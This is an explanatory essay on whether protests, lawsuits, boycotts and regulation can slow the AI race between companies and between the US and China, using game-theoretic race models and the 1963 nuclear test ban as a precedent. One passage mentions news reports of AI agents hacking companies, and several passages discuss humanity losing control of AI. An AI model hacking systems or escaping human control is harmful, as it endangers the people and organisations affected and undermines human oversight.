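# Public Pressure as a Check on AI Races, and the Privacy and Freedom Guarantees People Demand

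## How public pressure could reach an AI race

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build more capable artificial intelligence, in which each competitor fears that slowing down will let a rival win. Most of the leading companies are American: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with them. The American and Chinese governments support their companies because both see a lead in AI as a source of economic and military strength. The race is to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Building it takes enormous amounts of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI.

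Public pressure is any attempt by outsiders to change how a decision-making body acts, whether by votes, protest, lawsuits, purchases, refusal to work or local vetoes. Much of it has concerned particular uses of AI, such as an exam-grading algorithm or a facial recognition camera system. By 2026 campaigners were also targeting the race as a whole, asking for a temporary pause in training more capable systems or for a treaty between the United States and China.

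### Why no competitor stops alone

Some leaders of AI companies say the race is going too fast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. Two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page, presents the two remarks together. The protest organiser Michaël Trazzi noted at the time that both men had called for government intervention, and that the US government had not yet responded.

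A former software engineer at a San Francisco protest summed up the argument against slowing down first in Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026): if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China gains it. A company that pauses bears all the losses itself, in customers, investors and staff, while everyone shares any gain in safety, which may vanish if a rival carries on. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can conclude that falling behind them would make the world less safe.

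A national law removes part of the difficulty because it slows every company in the country together, but the rivalry between states remains. At talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither remark was an offer to slow down first. Researchers use formal models of races to try to work out whether the fear of slowing down first is justified, which depends on factors such as how close the rivals are and how dangerous they believe haste to be.

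Campaigners have designed a demand around this problem. In its invitation to a San Francisco march on 21 March 2026, the group Stop The AI Race asked each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if every other lab did the same. Such a pause is easy to promise, since the condition may never be met, and the demand leaves open who would check that everyone had stopped. Campbell (2026) reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that Trazzi, who leads the group, thought enforcement would be possible once everyone had agreed.

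A company that is pressured on its own therefore has a ready reply, and sometimes it sincerely believes that reply. Public pressure is more likely to slow the race if it constrains all the competitors at once or raises the price of something they all need.

### Five routes from outsiders to the people who decide

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) is the best collection of cases so far. It covers 43 disputes in which identifiable people made explicit demands of the companies or authorities behind an AI system. Most of these disputes concern one system or one contract, so they are better evidence of how pressure reaches those companies and authorities than of whether it can slow a race.

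Voters can press legislators and heads of government to limit AI by law. A legislator who supports a limit risks being blamed for lost investment and for any lead China gains afterwards. Companies lose time and sales under a limit, but less than if they paused alone, because their domestic rivals are bound too. This route has the longest reach because a statute can bind every developer in a country, and a treaty can bind more than one country. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities, and to temporarily pause advanced AI development. The laws campaigners have won are narrower. Pi and colleagues trace the Take It Down Act, a federal law against deepfake abuse, to prolonged advocacy by survivors and public-interest groups.

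Local permission matters because AI compute is housed in data centres, which need land, electricity and usually water, and a council or planning board can refuse them. A council that refuses forgoes tax revenue and promised jobs, and the developer loses the site or the months spent on it. Local activists have blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri, according to Pi and colleagues, who also describe a case in the town of Peculiar where non-disclosure agreements kept elected representatives from telling residents about the project. National governments can overrule a local refusal. At a London rally in December 2026, a campaigner from Nijjor Manush said that the housing minister had disregarded residents' and the council's objections to a scheme with a data centre in Brick Lane, according to *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026), a report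 for a socialist newspaper. A developer refused in one town can also try the next, so a single refusal just moves the compute elsewhere unless many places refuse.

Customers can put pressure on a company's management by threatening its revenue. But boycotts are a weak check on a race because people who leave one AI company often go to another. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* recounts a similar case involving a very large customer in early 2026, when OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the supplier of AI for the US military's classified systems after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. To slow the race as a whole, consumers would have to buy less AI, or reward a company for a limit that its rivals then had to match.

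Employees can put pressure on the same managers by withholding their skill instead of money. Experienced researchers are hard to replace, and a rival may well hire the ones who leave. But employees who take this route can lose their jobs and sometimes their shares. At Google, staff protests ended the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, failed, and Pi and colleagues point to terms in that contract that prevent Google from withdrawing its services.

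Courts can compel a company or an agency to act against its wishes. A defendant that loses may have to pay damages, disclose internal documents and change its practices. But plaintiffs generally need a right the law already recognises and a harm they can trace to the defendant, so it is much easier to sue over a wrongly cut benefit than over a catastrophe that may happen in five years. They also need a court that can enforce its orders against the defendant. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it falls outside their jurisdiction. Even successful cases can take a long time to bring change. In Idaho, disabled people challenging an algorithm that set their care budgets secured a settlement in 2017 that the state had still not fully carried out by 2026.

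### The groups and their marches

A march can't force anyone to act, so it can only work by influencing someone through one of these routes. The main protest groups differ in whom they hope to influence.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI, the oldest of these groups, in Utrecht in May 2023. It wants governments to agree to a temporary halt, overseen by an international agency, on training the most powerful general AI systems. It holds demonstrations and appeals to politicians. Stop AI, which activists formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, seeks a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to match people across most tasks. Its tactics also go further, and police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In late 2025 the group expelled a co-founder and warned OpenAI and the police that he might turn violent,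 but no attack followed.

The protest group Stop the AI Race marches to company headquarters. In March 2026 it addressed its demands to the chief executives. By September, when Trazzi called for a march from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall, the group was asking San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause within the city and asking company employees to join the appeal. In November it appealed to Trump and Xi. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports that members of QuitGPT, a campaign aimed at ChatGPT's users, were at the March protest.

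Pull the Plug is a British group founded at the end of 2025 by Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. On its *About Us* page, the group describes itself as non-violent and not opposed to AI as such. It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, groups chosen by lot that hear evidence and deliberate, and to treat their decisions on AI as binding.

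The coalition behind "Freeze AI Now" formed around Irreplaceable, an American non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched in August 2026. Irreplaceable lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. On 20 October it held a walkout in 50 US cities and campuses to demand a freeze on development while Congress writes rules, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

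On 14 November, days before the Shenzhen talks, Stop the AI Race gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco. PauseAI's French branch had called a march in Paris for the same day, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, according to an advance report by Boero (2026), *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*. A week later, PauseAI supporters marched from the BBC to Downing Street, which the Venezuelan outlet CiudadCCS reported in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) covers both that march and another on 5 December, whose demand Pull The Plug had set out in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*.

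| Date in 2026 | Place | Demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | London | Slow down; citizens' assemblies | About 300 at the peak, in Transformer; 500 over the day by Pull the Plug's count |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Each company to pause if all others do | "Dozens" in Campbell; nearly 200 in Tech Newsday |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | Freeze development; federal rules | About two dozen at the San Francisco site, in KQED |
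| 14 November | San Francisco and Paris | US–China treaty | About 150 in San Francisco, in Skai.gr |
| 21 November | London | Pause; international rules | About 1,000, in CiudadCCS and Mills |
| 5 December | London | Democratic oversight and regulation | "Hundreds", in Murden and Mills |

Crowd counts are rough. The organisers' event page lists 189 attendees for 21 March, which supports the higher figure, but the organisers have an interest in a high count. The trend in London is clearer. PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023, consisted of two people, according to one of them in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), and a protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. A march of a thousand is many times larger than either, but still small by London's standards. The crowds in San Francisco, where several of the companies have their offices, were smaller still.

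### Four grades of outcome

Campaign results fall into four grades. A halt stops the contested activity, a delay postpones it, a condition lets it continue on binding terms, and a statement changes only words. Pi and colleagues instead classify results by whether relief reached individuals, the system itself, wider policy or hardly anyone, but their cases supply examples of the four grades.

British students won a halt in 2020, when the government withdrew the algorithm that had set their A-level grades. The face-recognition system in São Paulo's metro is closer to a delay. The AI Incident Database, a public record of such episodes, lists it as suspended for violating passengers' privacy, but Pi and colleagues say the case is on appeal and authorities still defend the system. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books is an example of a condition, since the company agreed to pay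 $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated datasets but went on training models. The clearest example of a statement, which is not among the 43 cases, came from Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause.

A condition can slip to the grade of a statement if nobody enforces it, and the Idaho settlement came close to that for years. In these disputes, delay can also mean a tactic that institutions often use, which is to promise a reform and then put it off while the contested activity continues.

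One of the 43 cases, the open letter of March 2023, targeted the race itself. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Pi and colleagues class its outcome as minimal or unresolved. They contrast it with disputes that ended within a year, such as the A-level case and an eating disorder chatbot that its operator shut down. In those disputes, the harm was immediate, one institution had clearly caused it, and an easy alternative was available. The letter concerned future harms and challenged the commercial direction of an industry. This suggests that a campaign against the race is more likely to win conditions or statements than a halt, though one letter is weak evidence for a forecast.

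### Did the protest cause the change?

Hassabis's remark at Davos came four months after protesters gathered outside Google DeepMind to ask for exactly that commitment, and Stop The AI Race mentions the two together. The timing suggests the protest may have influenced him, but it proves little. He may already have held the view, or found it easy to say when nobody else had agreed.

Protest and a change in executives' tone can also have the same cause. In early September 2026, amid news reports of AI agents hacking companies, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, publicly accused its leaders and OpenAI's of gambling with people's lives. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, as Foot reported. Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman's warning followed on the 14th. PauseAI demonstrated at Downing Street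 on the 15th, and about two dozen people rallied in San Francisco on the 17th, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). Because these two protests came after the executives had spoken, the news and the insiders' warnings more likely prompted both the protests and the change of tone, even though the two would appear to coincide when viewed a year later.

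Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, restricted chats for minors after press scrutiny and regulatory pressure, while lawsuits over harm to teenagers were still under way. The sequence alone doesn't show how much each pressure contributed. Sometimes the target can give way easily, as in the A-level case, where the government could fall back on teachers' assessments. Pi and colleagues conclude that an institution's own view of what it would lose can matter at least as much as a campaign's visibility.

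Better evidence would come from the decision-makers' minutes, internal emails or testimony under oath, which can reveal whether they had planned the change before the protest and what they feared if they refused. The case that protest had an effect is also stronger if similar companies or towns that faced no protest carried on as before. The most convincing comparisons rely on chance, such as rain that keeps marchers at home in some cities but not others, because rain has no other obvious way of affecting the decision. Google's two contracts allow a rough comparison of similar cases. Staff protested against both and the company gave up only one, so protest alone was not enough, but the contracts differed in too many ways to isolate the reason.

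The 43 disputes are not enough to settle the matter, because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases that had been challenged. Their sample includes no similar systems that went uncontested, and it gives no success rate. It could also be a mistake to conclude that a protest had no effect because the race continued. The race might have gone faster without the protest, and finding out requires the same comparisons.

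## What models of races say about outside pressure

Researchers can use formal models to explore questions they can't test directly, such as whether AI companies would have moved faster in 2026 without the marches. The modeller specifies what each competitor gains by hurrying or holding back, works out what each would choose, then adds a penalty or removes a rival and works it out again. How far the results apply to real companies and states depends on the model's assumptions.

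### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

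Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Giving up a little safety makes a team more likely to win, which it cares about in proportion to e. But doing so also adds risk to the races the team would have won anyway, which is one in n if there are n teams. These two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. A high μ means skill counts for much more than risk-taking, and always makes the race safer.

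The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1, where dropping every precaution helps as much in the race as the largest possible lead in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

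More enmity between teams raises the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The race also becomes more dangerous when all the competitors know one another's capability, a result Armstrong and colleagues had not expected. The leader then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a narrow lead means few precautions. Their model leaves out uncertainty about rivals' precautions, so it gives no reason to keep safety practices secret.

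### Where public pressure would enter

The model does not include the public, but pressure could be added as a penalty for skimping on safety. Suppose a team loses k for dropping all its precautions, and proportionally less for dropping some, whether or not it wins. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, this penalty adds kμ/e to the equilibrium level of safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, a k of 0.1 cuts the risk from 50% to 40%. A small penalty reduces the risk here because teams can adjust their safety by degrees.

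Public pressure could also change the level of enmity between teams. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, all of which citizens can demand. In the two-team case, halving enmity removes the risk. But a public campaign that presents a rival's victory as a national catastrophe would raise enmity.

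In the model, pressure on the leader alone can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose every company knows the others' capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.6 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If protests slow the leader and reduce its capability by 0.2, its lead and safety level both fall to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 60%.

Pressure on resources has a similarly mixed effect in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it makes the technology more or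 less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. In this model, a campaign that deprived every company of data centres would therefore delay the technology without necessarily making it safer.

### How large a penalty must be

A simpler game, in which two players each choose to race or hold back, shows when pressure changes a decision. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Public pressure subtracts a penalty, p, from a player's payoff for racing.

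| A player's payoff | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 − p | 2 − p |

Without a penalty, each player gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty p for racing makes restraint the better choice if p is above 1, because 3 is then more than 4 − p against a restrained rival, and 1 is more than 2 − p against a racing rival. If both players face such a penalty, each does best to hold back whatever the other does, and both get 3.

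A penalty p below 1 doesn't change either player's choice. At p = 0.5, both still race, and each gets a payoff of 1.5 instead of 2. A company can likewise take fines, bad press and some lost customers and still keep racing.

If p is above 1 for only one player, that player restrains itself and gets 1, while its rival races and gets 4. Without any pressure, each would get 2. A company in the penalised player's position has good reason to fight a penalty it could accept if its rivals faced it too.

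The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the starting payoffs. It assumes that the winner's gain equals the loser's loss, and that whoever builds superintelligence may lose control of it, which would be a disaster for both sides. Racing against a restrained rival then has a negative expected payoff once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

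Above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will. A treaty then depends more on assuring each side that the other will hold back than on punishing violations. But a player who expects its rival to race still does better by racing, because if it held back, it would lose the race and still suffer any disaster the rival caused. A penalty p falls only on a player who races, so a large enough penalty makes holding back the better choice even for a player who doesn't trust its rival.

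One reader objected that leaders might value winning far more than the essay assumes, for instance because they hope advanced AI will spare them ageing and death. That would raise the threshold. Campaigners who persuade leaders that the danger is real can change their incentives without imposing any penalty, but they have to persuade leaders on both sides.

### Regulators, users and imitation

In evolutionary models, a population of virtual developers repeats the race many times, and developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning the most, so they don't have to calculate the best one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives developers three strategies: always take precautions, never take them, or start by taking them and then copy the rival's last move. Skipping precautions saves money and multiplies a developer's speed by s, but it may cause a setback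 that wipes out the developer's earnings.

When a large prize is close, precautions are better for developers as a group if the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is how many times as fast a developer becomes by cutting corners. Precautions spread by imitation only if that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Regulation helps in the range between them, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. It reduces useful innovation below 0.33 and is unnecessary above 0.78, where developers take precautions anyway. With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and there is no longer a range in which they take precautions voluntarily.

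The advice against regulating low risks depends on the model's measure of welfare, the competitors' average payoff. This measure excludes bystanders who would suffer from a disaster without sharing in the prize. If it included them, regulation would be justified at a lower level of risk.

Han and colleagues also included exposure, the closest thing in their model to a press scandal. A developer caught cutting corners earns nothing from that round's products. In one of their examples, the final prize is worth 100 for each round of the race, while the whole market for a round's products is worth 4, so exposure hardly matters to a developer who expects to win soon. When the prize is far off and developers rely on current sales, their behavior depends largely on monitoring. By this reasoning, scandals would least affect the companies that think they are closest to superintelligence.

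*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators as having their own interests. Enforcement costs them money, and in the basic version they always do better by neglecting it, however heavy the fines on unsafe developers. If unsafe AI harms its users, regulators end up not enforcing the rules, developers build unsafe AI, and users don't adopt it. Rewarding regulators for each offender they catch can produce a cycle. Enforcement makes developers comply, regulators then relax because there is nobody to catch, and unsafe products return.

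Users can break this cycle by adopting AI only when its regulator has a good record, because in the model adoption funds the regulator. This works when enforcement is cheap, but it failed when Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5, above the regulator's funding of 4. They acknowledge that the model does not fully capture the race between companies and omits competition between regulatory blocs, so it has little bearing on whether strict rules in one country help another.

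*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide over many rounds how often to pay for a check on a developer. Safe and widely used AI emerges only if the penalty for unsafe products exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally. If users trust blindly, developers can shift risk onto them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators as players because users need a source of information about developers and regulators. These models suggest that cheap, continuing scrutiny works better than a single burst of outrage, but they concern products that people can refuse to use, and citizens cannot opt out of a catastrophe in that way.

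Evidence from real people is only beginning to appear. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by one step, while an unsafe move advanced them by one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe move also added to the risk that the player would lose everything after winning or tying. This risk was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

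Players facing a maximum of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Their rival's moves mattered more. In the fullest statistical model, a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player who was level in the race and had just played safe would choose an unsafe move next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

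These last patterns come from exploratory analysis and do not establish cause. The experiment also did not vary the competition, and its disasters harmed only the player who took the risk. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that real competitors would respond to a penalty as predictably as the players in the two-by-two game, and to expect that companies could abandon their own restraint when they see a rival cutting corners.

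### Negotiators with a public behind them

The models so far treat a country as a single player. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) instead describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at the first level, and legislators, agencies, interest groups and voters at home must ratify the result at the second, either by a formal vote or by going along with it. Putnam calls the agreements that would pass at home a country's win-set. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

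A large win-set makes agreement more likely, but a small one helps a negotiator bargain, because the negotiator can plausibly say that a worse deal would never pass. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. If both countries narrow their win-sets to gain this advantage, they may leave no treaty that both could ratify.

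The more people expect to lose if talks fail, the more deals they will accept. A public frightened of uncontrolled AI would therefore widen its government's win-set, making a treaty more likely but possibly worsening its terms. The other side gains most when it knows that voters want a deal more than their leader does and might punish the leader for refusing. Putnam saw this in the Paris peace talks, where American discontent over the Vietnam War affected the settlement. A public that insists on strict terms gives its negotiator more leverage, provided the terms are not so strict that the other side rejects them.

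Pressure can also cross borders. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it through alone. American officials occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press them harder. In the same way, a Chinese proposal for limits on AI could help Americans who already want limits, and an American proposal could help Chinese officials who want them. But Putnam expected foreign pressure to be more likely to backfire when the public sees its source as an adversary, as many Americans and Chinese see each other.

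### Does pressure at home free China?

Critics of AI protest often argue that public pressure restrains democracies while leaving China free to race. This is the case of the one-sided penalty, where the United States gets a payoff of 1 and China gets 4. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a related 2024 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He reasoned that governments alarmed enough to want a treaty would also be strongly tempted to break it, because they would realise that falling months behind could be permanent.

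The objection is strongest against a halt to frontier training in one country and much weaker against limits on how AI is used. A city that bans police from using face recognition gives up a surveillance tool but does not noticeably slow the training of frontier models. The objection also does not apply directly to a demand that both countries stop together, such as the treaty that marchers in San Francisco and Paris called for in November 2026.

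It also assumes that China would race whatever the United States did. If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI enough, they are in a stag hunt and would prefer mutual restraint to racing. Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control over the technology is consistent with that, but it didn't commit him to anything. Each government would also still need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

In Putnam's theory, a dictatorship is freer to sign a deal because it has fewer people to satisfy, but for the same reason it can less credibly claim that opinion at home rules out a concession. A demanding American public could therefore help American negotiators in talks with Beijing, though only if Beijing wanted talks.

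The Chinese public does exert some pressure over AI. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a wildlife park that had started requiring annual pass holders to enter by face recognition. In 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him about 1,000 yuan, and in 2021 an appeals court also ordered it to delete his fingerprints. The courts refused to declare the park's face-recognition notices invalid, so he won relief for himself but did not stop the system.

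In March 2025, the Chinese internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security issued national rules that forbid organisations to make face recognition the only way to check identity where another method would do. The rules also ban face recognition equipment in private spaces such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. Guo's case had attracted wide attention, but the rules came several years later, after a general privacy law, so his contribution to them is uncertain. The rules exempt research and the training of algorithms, which are the activities that matter most to a race.

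Chinese citizens can sue over a camera, but organised pressure is much harder. They could hardly organise a march on DeepSeek's offices to demand a pause, because demonstrations need police permission. The only legal trade unions belong to a federation led by the Communist Party. In a 2013 study of deleted social media posts, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act.

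The objection is therefore partly right. Chinese citizens have won conditions on how organisations use AI, but nothing in this record suggests that they could penalise frontier development as heavily as American voters might. Chinese restraint would have to come mainly from the leadership's own fears or from a bargain with the United States. Pressure in a democracy is more likely to slow the race if it pushes the government towards that bargain than if it stops only domestic companies.

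### What the models cannot show

The payoffs in these models are assumptions. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between Washington and Beijing. In the two-player game, the penalty p has to exceed 1 only because the payoff is 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. If a company believed that racing alone was worth 40, the penalty would have to exceed 37. Two people can therefore accept the same model and disagree completely about whether a boycott or a fine could matter.

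The models also treat pressure as fixed in advance. In reality, a company can lobby to weaken a penalty, and a disaster or a provocative product launch can suddenly strengthen one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for leaving out how people interpret events, mobilise and provoke others to mobilise against them. The same criticism applies to these models, none of which can explain why a protest movement forms or whether its demands will persuade voters or alienate them.

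Most existing models also assume that the winner takes everything, according to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). If several companies can prosper at once, they have less reason to race, and a smaller penalty might be enough. The review's open questions include how public scandals change developers' incentives, and when users' decisions to trust or reject AI slow a race or speed it up.

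## Historical cases: weapons and genetic engineering

Campaigners tried to restrain powerful technologies long before AI, sometimes against governments that feared falling behind a rival. Those campaigns provide evidence about things formal models leave out, including what officials give up to satisfy a movement.

The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to stop a kind of nuclear test that both considered useful, which shows that rivals can agree to restraint. But individual cases don't show how often public pressure succeeds, and it is easy to overestimate this because people mostly study campaigns that seem to have won. The organisers of the Stockholm Appeal, a communist-backed petition of 1950 for a ban on atomic weapons, claimed hundreds of millions of signatures, but no government gave up a weapon.

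Hindsight can also make a campaign look unnecessary, because a technology that a country has abandoned may seem never to have been viable. A campaign's effect is how much it changes the probability of restraint. If a government had a 50% chance of stopping anyway and protest raised that to 70%, protest added 20 percentage points, though an observer sees only that the government stopped. Nobody can measure these probabilities for a single decision, but comparing a successful campaign with a less successful one against a similar technology gives a rough idea of what made the difference.

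### The end of nuclear tests in the open air

Nuclear powers tested weapons to improve their designs, and until 1958 they routinely did so in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific yielded 15 megatons, almost twice what the testers expected. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one man's death. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts about strontium-90, a radioactive element that passes through milk into children's bones.

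Citizens could check part of this themselves. A committee in St Louis asked parents to donate their children's baby teeth. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* reports that children born there in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, and links the findings to the 1963 treaty. That comparison could not have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 had not yet lost any teeth when the governments signed it. But the committee had published results in 1961, and Kennedy telephoned one of its founders in spring 1962.

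The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) had about 25,000 members, and the chemist Linus Pauling gathered 11,000 signatures for a test ban from scientists in 49 countries, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Protest Movements*. On 1 November 1961, Women Strike for Peace held a one-day strike in 60 American cities. The organisers estimated that 50,000 women took part, but the group's own historian could not confirm the figure (Robinson 2021, *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*). The group focused on fallout in milk, and some members urged households to boycott fresh milk or threaten to cancel deliveries.

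Public pressure influenced the White House largely by raising fears of isolation abroad. In 1954 Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later warned him that the political losses from further nuclear tests would outweigh the slight military gains, as Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023) recounts. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally, which made it more awkward for the United States to refuse to stop. That autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended tests and began to negotiate.

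The suspension lasted almost three years. Soviet and American military leaders both wanted to resume testing, and Khrushchev resumed first, in September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. Kennedy followed with underground tests the same month and atmospheric tests in April 1962. The American public had not consistently opposed testing. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* cites a Gallup poll from July 1961, before the Soviet tests, in which people approved of testing by two to one.

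The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into trying again for a treaty. In *Looking Back*, the historian Lawrence Wittner writes that Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE, played a critical role as a private go-between for the two leaders. Cousins could do this because Kennedy already wanted a treaty.

The treaty's scope depended on what each side could check. A rival can detect an atmospheric test from a distance, but an underground test resembles a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet territory. It first asked for about 20 visits a year and later considered as few as five, while Khrushchev, who feared spies, offered two or three. They disagreed partly because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, an error that went unnoticed for years because their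 work was highly classified. By leaving underground tests out, the negotiators removed the need for inspections and finished in less than two weeks.

The campaign thus won a halt to American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but it restricted nuclear testing as a whole without ending it. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, explain that Kennedy won the military chiefs' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Underground testing went on for three more decades. France and China never signed, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The superpowers also spared each other public criticism when underground tests leaked radioactive material, under what National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes as a "gentlemen's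 agreement". One such leak, from an American test in 1970, threw up a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet high.

The partial victory also weakened the movement. Kimball and Boese write that public pressure for a complete ban fell once the fallout was gone, and Waging Nonviolence's *Mass mobilization stopped nuclear war* (2017) attributes the movement's decline after 1963 partly to complacency about the treaty. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

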